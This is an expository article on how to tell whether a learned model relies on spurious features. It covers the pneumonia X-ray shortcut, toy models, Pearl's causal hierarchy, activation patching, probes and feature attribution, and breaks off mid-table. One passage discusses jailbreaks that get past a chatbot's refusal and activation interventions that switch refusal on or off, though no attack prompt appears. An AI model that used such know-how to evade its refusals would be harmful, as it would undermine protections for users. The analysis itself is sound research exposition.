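# Causal and correlational evidence about what a learned model relies on

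## What it means for a learned model to rely on the wrong feature

A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs whose form comes from training on data; today it is usually a neural network. Nobody writes its rule down. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples, and many different rules can match the same examples. A model can therefore give right answers for wrong reasons, by following something that merely accompanied the right feature in its data, and it will go on being right for as long as the two stay together. Researchers know the problem as shortcut learning, as reliance on spurious correlations, or as the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around him. (The names belong to separate research communities, which mostly cite their own work, as Delzer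 and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, complain.)

### A pneumonia detector and its hospitals

The best-known medical case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and kept a third set, from Indiana, for testing. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

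The network trained on data from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new patients from the two combined. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone, 0.733 on the NIH patients alone, and 0.815 in Indiana.

A pneumonia model did better on X-rays from two hospitals combined than on those from either one, because pneumonia was much more common at one of them. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. In roughly three out of four pairs of a sick and a healthy patient from the combined test set, the sick patient therefore comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, so a model that detects only the hospital ranks most pairs correctly. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, they got an AUC of 0.861.

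The researchers also built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When Mount Sinai and the NIH both had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on those two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the score rose to 0.899 on those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is the best evidence in the study, because the researchers themselves changed how well the hospital predicted pneumonia while holding the overall rate fixed.

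Retellings often add a detail that the study does not support. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, write that the pneumonia model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But the heatmaps that highlighted the token came from a different network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. That network was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and it hardly needed the token, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source. The X-rays therefore contained plenty of information about the hospital, but nobody tested whether the pneumonia network got it from the token.

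The problem seen in the small networks of 2018 persists in newer models. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a text-only model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. It beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison on the held-out test questions. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) report a cirrhosis classifier that scored 0.726 on patients from one MRI scanner when its training data included other patients from that scanner, and 0.171, far worse than guessing, when it did not. The gap led them to a bug that testing with all scanners mixed had hidden. The bug had emptied the liver region in 115 of 460 examinations.

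### Features, reliance and misconceptions

The person who trains a model usually has a rule in mind, even if they could not write it out. A *core feature* is a property of the input that this intended rule depends on, such as the signs of infection in the lungs. A *spurious feature* is a property that correlates with the right answer in the data but that the rule does not depend on, such as the hospital. A network's *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes, layer by layer, between input and output.

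A model *relies* on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest of the input held fixed, would change its output on some inputs. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give the negative of this definition in symbols. A model f does not depend on feature j if there is a function g such that

f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for all x,

where x₋ⱼ is the input with feature j left out. The words "for all x" matter a good deal, because they take in combinations of features that never turned up in the data. Suppose two features X₁ and X₂ are always equal. The rule "output X₂" and the rule "output the average of X₁ and X₂" then agree on every case that occurs. But the average relies on X₁, since it gives 0 for the input (0, 0) and 1 for the input (2, 0), and the plain rule gives 0 for both. No quantity of data in which X₁ equals X₂ can tell these rules apart by their outputs.

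A *misconception* is any difference between the rule a model learned and the intended rule. A misconception is subtler when fewer inputs reveal it. Inputs are *in-distribution* if they are the kind the training data contained, such as new patients at Mount Sinai, and *out-of-distribution* if they are another kind, such as the patients in Indiana. A model can have a misconception and still make no in-distribution errors.

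### Two senses of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that it arose by chance or that a third variable causes both. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang read 65 papers on the subject and found very few that defined it causally. In most, the definition depended on whether the correlation was relevant to the task, held on new data, would be used by a human, or did harm.

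*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spurious features relative to the task. Its running example is a classifier that must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Waterbirds tend to appear in front of water, both in the world and in the data, but the background is spurious because the task is to classify the bird. If the task were to name the habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird's plumage would be spurious. Other spurious correlations come from how people collected the data, for example if only the waterbird photographs happened to carry a photographer's signature.

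The two usages rest on two questions that people often confuse. One is which features cause the label in the world, and the other is which features cause the model's output. A small causal system shows how much the answers can differ.

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables with an equation for each, saying how it is computed from its causes. Bell and Wang's example of a spurious correlation, the moon, supplies three variables. Consider only nights with a full moon or a half moon, and let P be 1 if the moon is full. Let L be 1 if the night is bright, and T be 1 if the difference between high and low tide is large. A full moon brings both a bright night and a large tide, so in simplified form

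L := P and T := P.

The sign ":=" shows the direction of the computation. Anyone who observes a bright night can correctly predict a large tide every time.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value while the rest of the system runs as usual. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(L = 1) means: delete the equation for L, put L = 1 in its place, and leave the equation for T alone. Floodlights over the harbour would do it. The tide still follows the moon, so if half the nights have a full moon,

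P(T = 1 | L = 1) = 1, but P(T = 1 | do(L = 1)) = 1/2.

The correlation between light and tide is perfect, useful and, in the statistician's sense, spurious.

Suppose somebody trains a model to forecast the tide from the light, and it learns the rule O := L, where O is its output. Under do(L = 1), the model forecasts "large tide" every night. The light fully determines the forecast even though it has no effect on the tide, so a feature can be spurious in the world and still be fully causal in the model.

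In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, whatever the causal relations between the corresponding things outside the computer. They allow that the attribute a model predicts may itself cause the features it predicts from. This is normal in medicine. Pneumonia causes the shadow on the X-ray, not the reverse, yet a good detector should use the shadow. Knowing what causes a disease therefore does not settle which features a model should rely on, let alone which ones it does rely on.

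The same notation works inside a network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write do(h := h̃) for replacing the activations h at some layer with chosen values h̃ while the later layers compute as before. Experimenters can carry out such interventions at will in a network, unlike with the tide. But observations, interventions and counterfactuals support claims of different strengths.

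### Five models that agree on the data

The examples here are five toy models, because real networks are too complicated to show cleanly which test distinguishes which misconception. Each input has three properties, each 0 or 1: a core cue X, a side cue Z and a rare marker R. The intended rule is to output X. In the data, Z always equals X and R is always 0, so the only inputs that occur are (X, Z, R) = (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0).

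A feature can match the label perfectly in real training data as well as in data built for an experiment. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, point out that many early COVID-19 detectors learned from positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any systematic difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a dataset deliberately made this way, by filtering restaurant reviews so that every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative review did.

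The five models are these:

- **M1** outputs X.
- **M2** outputs Z.
- **M3** outputs X, and also stores Z among its activations without using it.
- **M4** outputs "X or Z", that is, 1 if at least one of the two is 1.
- **M5** outputs X, except that it outputs Z when R is 1.

All five models score 100% on the data. This is obvious for M1 and M3. M2 succeeds because Z equals X, and M4 succeeds because "X or Z" is then the same as X. M5's exception never applies because R is never 1.

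The models give different outputs when the cues conflict. The table shows their outputs with R = 0. Its last column lists the inputs on which the model relies on Z, meaning that switching Z from 0 to 1 changes the output.

| Model | Accuracy on the data | Output for X=1, Z=0 (correct: 1) | Output for X=0, Z=1 (correct: 0) | Where Z affects the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 100% | 1 | 0 | nowhere |
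| M2 | 100% | **0** | **1** | everywhere |
| M3 | 100% | 1 | 0 | nowhere |
| M4 | 100% | 1 | **1** | where X = 0 |
| M5 | 100% | 1 | 0 | where R = 1 |

Other functions also fit the data. Three binary properties make eight possible inputs, and the data determine the output for two of them. Each of the other six outputs can take either value, so 2⁶ = 64 functions score perfectly, only one of which is the intended rule. Bell and Wang make the general point that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly and that developers have only limited control over which one training produces.

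M1 does not rely on the wrong feature, Z, but its output correlates perfectly with Z in the data. M1 outputs 1 for every input observed to have Z = 1. If an experimenter sets Z to 1 and leaves X alone, M1 outputs 1 only as often as X is 1. Janzing and colleagues use the same two-cue model to illustrate an irrelevant feature.

M3 computes the same function as M1, so it has no misconception either, but its internals differ. It has two activations, h₁ = X and h₂ = Z, and outputs h₁, so the interventions do(h₂ = 0) and do(h₂ = 1) don't change its output. Someone who inspected M3's activations would find the side cue in h₂ and might wrongly conclude that M3 relies on it.

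Much current work on medical images depends on the distinction between what a model encodes and what it relies on. Pritha and colleagues found that every representation they tested encoded the scanner, with AUCs from 0.857 to 0.998 for recognising it, but the strength of that signal did not predict how well a model worked on a new scanner. In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) reached a similar conclusion from brain scans in 17 datasets. Features that encoded the source dataset often failed on new datasets because the networks represented the image content itself differently in each dataset, not because the features encoded the source. Removing the source information never improved how well predictions of scan type transferred.

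M2 is the textbook shortcut, and testing it on either conflicting input reveals the problem. M4 is harder to catch because it errs only for X = 0, Z = 1. A tester who only removed the side cue from positive examples would see correct answers and pass it. M4 relies on the core cue when Z is 0, but it also relies on the side cue. The pneumonia network of 2018 was probably closer to a graded version of M4 than to M2. Its score of 0.931 exceeded the 0.861 achievable from the hospital alone, and it ranked patients better than chance within each hospital, so it must have used something besides the hospital. But some of what it used may not have been signs of disease. Within Mount Sinai, X-rays taken with portable machines showed pneumonia more often on the inpatient wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), and another of Zech and colleagues' networks told the two departments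 apart without error.

M5 answers both conflicting inputs correctly when R = 0. When R = 1, it behaves like M2, outputting 0 for X = 1, Z = 0 and 1 for X = 0, Z = 1. M5 errs on two of the eight possible inputs, just as M4 does, but this count doesn't reflect how rarely M5's two inputs would occur. Suppose that outside the training data X and Z vary independently, each being 1 half the time, and that R is 1 on one input in a million, independently of both. M2 then errs on half of all inputs, M4 on a quarter, and M5 on one in two million.

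## What observation, intervention and counterfactual evidence can each show

Nobody can tell the five toy models apart by observing their outputs on the data. An experimenter can also change something inside a model, or ask what the model would have done on one particular input if something had been different. Judea Pearl arranged these kinds of evidence in a three-level hierarchy: association, intervention and counterfactual.

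### The three levels

Let h be some part of a network's activations, v a value that h could take, and y an output. The three levels are:

- Association, P(y | h = v): among the runs in which h happened to be v, how often was the output y?
- Intervention, P(y | do(h = v)): if an experimenter sets h to v on every run, how often is the output y?
- Counterfactual, y(x₀; h ← v): on this input x₀, what would the output have been had h been v?

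Observation, intervention and counterfactual evidence give different results for M3, which stores the side cue in h₂ without using it. In the data, P(O = 1 | h₂ = 1) is 1. If half the inputs have X = 1, P(O = 1 | do(h₂ = 1)) is 1/2. On the input (0, 0, 0), M3 would still have output 0 if h₂ had been 1.

An intervention probability is an average over inputs, so it can hide differences between them. Suppose, as before, that X is 1 half the time and R is 1 one time in a million. The difference that the side cue makes, P(O = 1 | do(Z = 1)) − P(O = 1 | do(Z = 0)), is then 0 for M1 and M3, 1 for M2, 1/2 for M4 and 0.000001 for M5. The average for M4 doesn't show that M4 relies on Z only where X is 0, but counterfactuals can show this because they consider each input separately. On (1, 1, 0), for example, M4 would still have output 1 had Z been 0.

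The same goes for activation patching, in which an experimenter replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that a patching score is an average over the population of tests the experimenter chose.

Higher levels determine lower ones. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes moving to a lower level as a kind of projection, in which the counterfactuals for all inputs determine the results of every intervention, and observation is an intervention that changes nothing.

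### A refusal at each level

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. Suppose researchers run it on many prompts, record the activations h at one layer, and note whether it refuses (y = 1) or complies (y = 0).

If P(y | h) differs from P(y), the activations carry information about refusal. This supports the claim that refusal is *decodable* from the layer, meaning a separate classifier can predict it from h. It doesn't show that the layer represents or computes refusal. An earlier layer might detect another property of the prompt, such as a mention of weapons, and then both change h and trigger the refusal by another route. The layer would then be like h₂ in M3.

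Next, the researchers set h to chosen values h̃ and find that the refusal rate changes. This shows that intervening on this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They can't yet call it *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the network might have the same effect. They also don't know whether the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the refusal.

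The counterfactual version starts from one successful jailbreak, in which the model had activations h₀ on prompt x₀ and gave a harmful answer. The researchers look for a value h̃ such that y(x₀; h ← h̃) is a refusal. If they find one, they know that changing h₀ to h̃ would have caused a refusal on this run, but not whether it would do so on any other prompt.

A counterfactual finding isn't always more useful than an observational one. The causal hierarchy ranks complete sets of answers rather than single findings, and someone deciding whether to deploy a chatbot may learn more from its refusal rate over a thousand prompts than from one counterfactual.

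### Why one level does not settle the next

Observation alone cannot determine the effects of interventions. For example, two networks can both compute h := X, but network A then outputs h, while network B outputs X directly, along a path that bypasses h. In both networks h and the output always equal X, so every correlation among the three is identical, however many runs are recorded. But under do(h = 1), A always outputs 1, while B outputs 1 only when X is 1. Because the recorded values fit both networks, no method that uses only those values can determine which effect the intervention would have.

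In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that, for almost every structural causal model, the facts at a lower level leave some question at a higher level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. Interventional facts are enough to answer every counterfactual question in a few models, such as one in which X is a fair coin and Y copies it, but associational facts are never enough to answer every interventional question.

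The main example shows both steps. Each patient has two hidden fair coins. X is 1 if the patient receives a treatment, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers.

- In system A, the first coin decides the treatment and the second decides recovery.
- In system B, patients receive the treatment if their coins match. They recover if the first coin is heads. They would also recover if they were treated with the first coin tails and the second heads.
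- In system C, the first coin decides the treatment. Treated patients recover if the second coin is heads, and untreated patients if it is tails.

| Quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of each combination of X and Y | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Chance of recovery if everybody is treated | 1/2 | **3/4** | 1/2 |
| Chance of recovery if nobody is treated | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a treated patient who did not recover would have recovered untreated | 0 | 0 | **1** |

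Observation can't distinguish A, B and C from one another. B's extra clause never operates by itself, because patients whose coins differ don't get the treatment. The exception in M5 doesn't show up in its training data for the same reason. An experiment that treats everybody distinguishes B from the other two, but no experiment of this kind separates A from C. The average effect is zero in both, because the treatment makes no difference to anybody in A, while in C it determines every patient's outcome but helps half of them and harms the other half.

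Evidence from a lower level can point in the wrong direction. In another of their examples, doctors give a drug mostly to patients with a symptom that only people with natural resistance to the disease develop. About 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. But 25% would survive if everybody took the drug, and 40% would survive if nobody did. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived if they had taken it.

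Observational data can also leave out a large amount of information about interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a description of constant length is enough to answer every observational question, but answering the questions about interventions takes on the order of n² bits for a system of size n. Even unlimited observational data do not supply the missing information.

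Causal inference from weaker data is still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress, but it requires added assumptions, for example about which variables can affect which. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* gives algorithms for computing higher-level answers from lower-level information whenever this is possible.

### Rerunning a known computation

The theorem matters most to people who can't see the mechanism, such as doctors who can't see the coins. Anyone with a network's weights has the whole mechanism. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) says that the network's graph of computations is already its causal graph. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls neural networks "*complete* causal graphs" because they fully explain how an input becomes an output. Pearl wrote in the note *3 layer causal hierarchy* that computing counterfactuals requires structural equations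 or knowledge of their properties, and a researcher studying a network has the equations.

Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps. *Abduction* infers the hidden background factors from what happened. *Action* sets the variable of interest to its new value. *Prediction* computes the outcome with the background factors unchanged. For the treated patient who did not recover, we infer by abduction that the second coin was tails, and prediction then gives opposite answers in A and C.

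Joshi and colleagues apply the recipe to a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have output if its layer 5 activations had been the ones it computes for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that ordinary patching performs only the action step and lacks the structural model that the other two steps need. They therefore treat most counterfactual statements in interpretability as intervention results phrased as counterfactuals.

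Patching seems to give counterfactual evidence when the run is deterministic. The input and the weights fix every activation, so abduction has no unobserved variables left to infer. Running the network's later layers on the patched activations then carries out the prediction step. If the patched model outputs "Rome", that is what the model would have output on this input with those activations. The coding rules that Joshi and colleagues wrote for an audit of other papers also place patching at the counterfactual level when the claim concerns a single prompt.

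The same reasoning applies to their example of necessity. They write that to claim a set of components S was necessary for an output, one must show that the output on this input would have been different without S. Setting S to zero and rerunning the input can show this, but only for that input and that way of removing S.

Language models usually sample their words at random, which brings back a hidden factor. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) deals with it by separating the randomness from the rest of the computation. The model gives each possible next word a score. Adding a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and picking the word with the highest total is equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities.

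Suppose "Sure" has a score of 1.5 and "Sorry" a score of 1.0. Adding random numbers of 0.2 and 0.4 gives totals of 1.7 and 1.4, so the model outputs "Sure". If an intervention raises the score of "Sorry" to 1.8, the same random numbers give 1.7 and 2.2, and the model outputs "Sorry". With fresh random numbers, the experiment would only show how likely "Sorry" had become. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records the random numbers and replays them to generate altered versions of student essays. When only the text survives, the 2024 method performs abduction by inferring random numbers that could have produced it.

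Joshi and colleagues are right that a counterfactual must specify what stays fixed. An experimenter who changes one component can let a later component respond or hold it at its original value, and the two choices may give different outputs. But the experimenter can run both and report which choice produced each output.

### Counterfactuals about concepts

It is harder to determine how a model would have responded if a request had been more or less polite, because nothing in the weights marks which activations represent politeness. Suppose an activation h is high for polite prompts, which also tend to be longer in the data. An experimenter lowers h on a polite prompt, and the model refuses. This shows that lowering h causes a refusal on that prompt, but not whether lowering h is equivalent to making the request ruder, making it shorter, or changing some other property that we have no name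 for.

Connecting activations to concepts requires an *alignment map*, a function that matches each variable to the part of the activations that represents it. In one track of the competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants had to find such correspondences. An entry succeeded to the extent that changing the concept in a simple causal model had the same effect as changing the matching component in the network. Finding these correspondences requires examples in which the concept varies separately from the concepts it usually occurs with. Joshi and colleagues note that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, even a method with a mathematical guarantee will not recover them separately.

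A further ambiguity arises when we ask what toy model M3 would have output on the input (1, 1, 0) if h₂ had been 0. If an experimenter overwrites h₂, the answer is 1. But the question could also be about an input that naturally produces h₂ = 0. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) takes this approach, changing the input and running it through the unchanged network. The answer then depends on the new input, because (0, 0, 0) gives 0 and (1, 0, 0) gives 1. Since (0, 0, 0) changes the core cue as well as the side cue, its different output is no evidence that M3 relies on h₂.

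Joshi and colleagues claim that counterfactuals in general remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This is fair for counterfactuals about concepts, where the supervision would consist of examples that vary one concept at a time. But it is mistaken for counterfactuals about activations, because anyone who can run the model can check them.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "counterfactual". The ICML conference abstract of the same paper describes counterfactuals as predictions of behaviour on unseen examples, and calls them "often unverifiable in current studies". Predicting unseen examples is a problem of generalisation, which arises at every level. In their 2026 seminar talk *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, Jin and Harrasse use the same three levels, but their third concerns what would happen under different mechanisms. *Missed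 Causes and Ambiguous Effects* applies the word to any activation that a component would not naturally have on the given input. Depending on which of these last two senses is meant, a patched run may or may not be a counterfactual.

Even if a tester can check any one counterfactual, they may not be able to check them all. M5 gives the correct answer on both inputs in the data whatever value the tester gives Z, so the tester has to think of trying R = 1.

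### Identifiability and equivalence classes

Observational, interventional and counterfactual evidence is usually consistent with several hypotheses. An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that the available observations and experiments cannot distinguish. A quantity is *identifiable* if it has the same value under every hypothesis in the class, so the evidence determines it even when it doesn't determine which hypothesis is true.

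The 64 functions that fit the toy data form an equivalence class. Accuracy on the data is identifiable because all of them share it, but reliance on the side cue is not. If a tester tries the two conflicting inputs with R = 0 and gets the correct answers, this rules out M2 and M4 and leaves 16 functions. All 16 ignore the side cue when R = 0, so reliance on the cue is now identifiable for R = 0. It is still not identifiable for R = 1, because M1 and M5 are both in the remaining class.

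M1 and M3 give the same outputs on all eight inputs, so a tester can tell them apart only by looking inside them. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Someone who cares only about outputs doesn't need to distinguish M1 from M3.

Interventions leave equivalence classes too. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out which hypotheses survive when experimenters patch one component at a time. In a simple case, component A feeds component B, so that B's value b normally equals A's value a, and both are 0 on the original prompt. Compare two hypotheses about the output y:

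y = b and y = b + a(b − a).

If the experimenter patches only A, then b = a, so the extra term is zero. If the experimenter patches only B, a stays at 0, so the extra term is again zero. No number of these single patches can separate the hypotheses. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 together separates them, because the result is 0 under the first hypothesis and −1 under the second.

For idealised connections of this kind, single patches miss 30% of the dimensions of the space of cubic formulas when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five. The problem was milder in real networks. In 185 runs on three language models, single patches always detected at least some trace of each formula, but in 171 of the runs the predicted interaction showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when Kadu and colleagues patched both components. They also tested one connection in a well-known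 circuit, a group of components that earlier researchers had credited with a particular task in the small language model GPT-2. Changing the earlier component altered the later one's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, so single patches would have been a good guide there, though they could not have shown this on their own.

### How often papers claim more than they show

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Under human oversight, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 separately classified each claim's method and wording as association, intervention or counterfactual. For example, training a classifier on activations counted as association, and patching usually counted as intervention. In the wording, "predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual.

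In 99 of the 185 scored claims (53.5%), the wording was at a higher level than the method, and in 23 of those it was two levels higher. The rate was nearly the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it. Joshi and colleagues present the figure as a measure of how readers could take the wording, and warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

"About half" is a rough estimate. When seven language models classified the same claims under identical instructions, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, with Claude Opus 4.5 itself at 42%. Agreement about the level of the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the 0.6 that the researchers set in advance. Treating some conventional phrases more leniently lowered the original rate to 47%. Humans fact-checked only 43 claims.

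More seriously, the coding rules conflict with other parts of the same paper. They place "encodes" at the counterfactual level, while the paper's checklist for authors places it at association. A paper that trains a classifier on activations and writes "the model encodes sentiment" therefore has the largest possible gap under the rules and none under the checklist. The rules also treat "the circuit" as counterfactual wording because it implies that there is only one. But Joshi and colleagues correctly say elsewhere that uniqueness depends on identifiability, not on levels, since no counterfactual about a single run could show that a circuit is the only one.

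Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether such papers have a section stating the assumptions under which their experiments would single out the claimed cause. None of the ten papers in the first round had one, and five offered a performance score as causal support without separating it from those assumptions. In a second round, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one. The first round is better evidence about the papers it covered because a single coder searched their main text. However, Lin and Liu picked those papers by hand and do not claim that they represent the field.

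## Probes, attributions and other correlational evidence

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Probes take little compute and don't change the model, so people often use them first. But they only provide evidence of association, so they can't establish what the model relies on.

### What a probe measures

Belinkov (2021) describes the probing procedure in *Probing Classifiers*. A researcher freezes a trained model and runs it on examples labelled with a property z. For a model that judges the sentiment of texts, z might be each word's part of speech. The researcher records the activations h at one layer, trains a small classifier to predict z from h, and tests the classifier on new examples.

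Probe accuracy well above chance shows that z is decodable from h. The probe estimates the mutual information between h and z, which is how much knowing h reduces uncertainty about z. The procedure does not use the model's output.

To illustrate this with the toy models, suppose that M1 stores only h₁ = X, M2 stores only Z, M3 and M4 each store h₁ = X and h₂ = Z, and M5 stores all three properties. The table gives the accuracy of a good probe for the side cue Z, first on the original data and then on new examples in which X and Z vary independently.

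| Model | Probe for Z, original data | Probe for Z, cues independent | Does the model rely on Z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 100% | 50% | no |
| M2 | 100% | 100% | yes |
| M3 | 100% | 100% | no |
| M4 | 100% | 100% | yes, where X = 0 |
| M5 | 100% | 100% | yes, where R = 1 |

In the original data, the probe appears to detect Z in M1 because it detects X, which always equals Z. Varying the cues independently removes this error but not the error about M3. M3 and M4 have identical activations on every input, so any probe gives the same result for both. They differ only afterwards, when M3 ignores h₂ and M4 outputs "h₁ or h₂".

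*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more natural case of the M1 problem. A hypothetical model translates into Spanish, and in its training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. One neuron determines whether the model writes the masculine "el". That neuron could detect doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it could detect men, which would be unobjectionable. The training data fit both readings.

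### Controls for probes

Two papers from 2019 and 2020 shaped how people now interpret probing results. Both studied networks much smaller than today's language models, but their arguments don't depend on network size.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a powerful probe might learn a property instead of detecting it in the activations. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. They also invented a *control task*, for which they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

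A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe's accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second.

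*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike language and rewarding pure memorisation, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has a single tag in the control task. It proposes comparing the information in the activations before and after applying a function to them. According to Belinkov, later work found this criterion almost equivalent to the control-task one.

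Neither control helps with M3, because a probe that copies h₂ has memorised nothing.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes can detect information that a network doesn't need for its task. They trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of the resulting networks still distinguished past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on equally many sentences of mixed tense, where chance was 50%. Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal.

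This shows that the task didn't need tense. It doesn't quite show that the network didn't use tense, because a property that never varies in training is like the marker R in the toy data, which M5 relies on. In a more convincing second experiment, networks judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings. Relying on the c would often have produced wrong answers, so training discouraged it. Probes still detected the c well above chance, though less well in networks with fewer units.

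Information that is easy to extract may still be more likely to matter. Belinkov's review mentions one study in which predictions tended to be more consistent with a property when it was easier to extract, but also another in which the features that probed well were not the ones that mattered in further training. To find out whether a given model relies on the information, researchers must intervene by removing it and checking whether the output changes.

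### Feature attribution

*Feature attribution* works on inputs. It gives each feature of one particular input a score for its contribution to the output. The simplest score is the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes slightly. Two popular methods also use a baseline, such as a black image or a sample of training data:

- *Integrated Gradients* averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and multiplies the average by the distance xⱼ − x′ⱼ.
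- *SHAP* switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders.

With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1, 0) as the input, SHAP gives the side cue a score of 0 in M1 and M3, 1 in M2, and 1/2 in M4. SHAP does better than a probe can because it runs the models on (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which never occur in the data. It makes a small set of interventions on the input and summarises the results in one number per feature.

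The summary loses information. M4's score of 1/2 suggests that the side cue matters on (1, 1, 0), but switching it off there leaves the output at 1. M5 scores 0, like M1, because R is 0 in both the baseline and the input.

Another version of SHAP fills in the features not yet revealed with values from cases that match the revealed ones, so it only runs the model on inputs that occur in the data. Every case with Z = 1 also has X = 1, so revealing Z = 1 raises M1's expected output from 1/2 to 1, and Z gets as much credit as X. Janzing and colleagues warned against this version for this reason.

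### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, prove a limit on methods that have two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(baseline)].

A feature attribution method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

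A model with a single feature is enough to show the difficulty, because completeness alone then determines the score. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the score is f(1) − f(0). Each of the four models below consists of two straight lines that meet at 0.5, and the second continues past 1.

| Model | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
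| f₂ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| f₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

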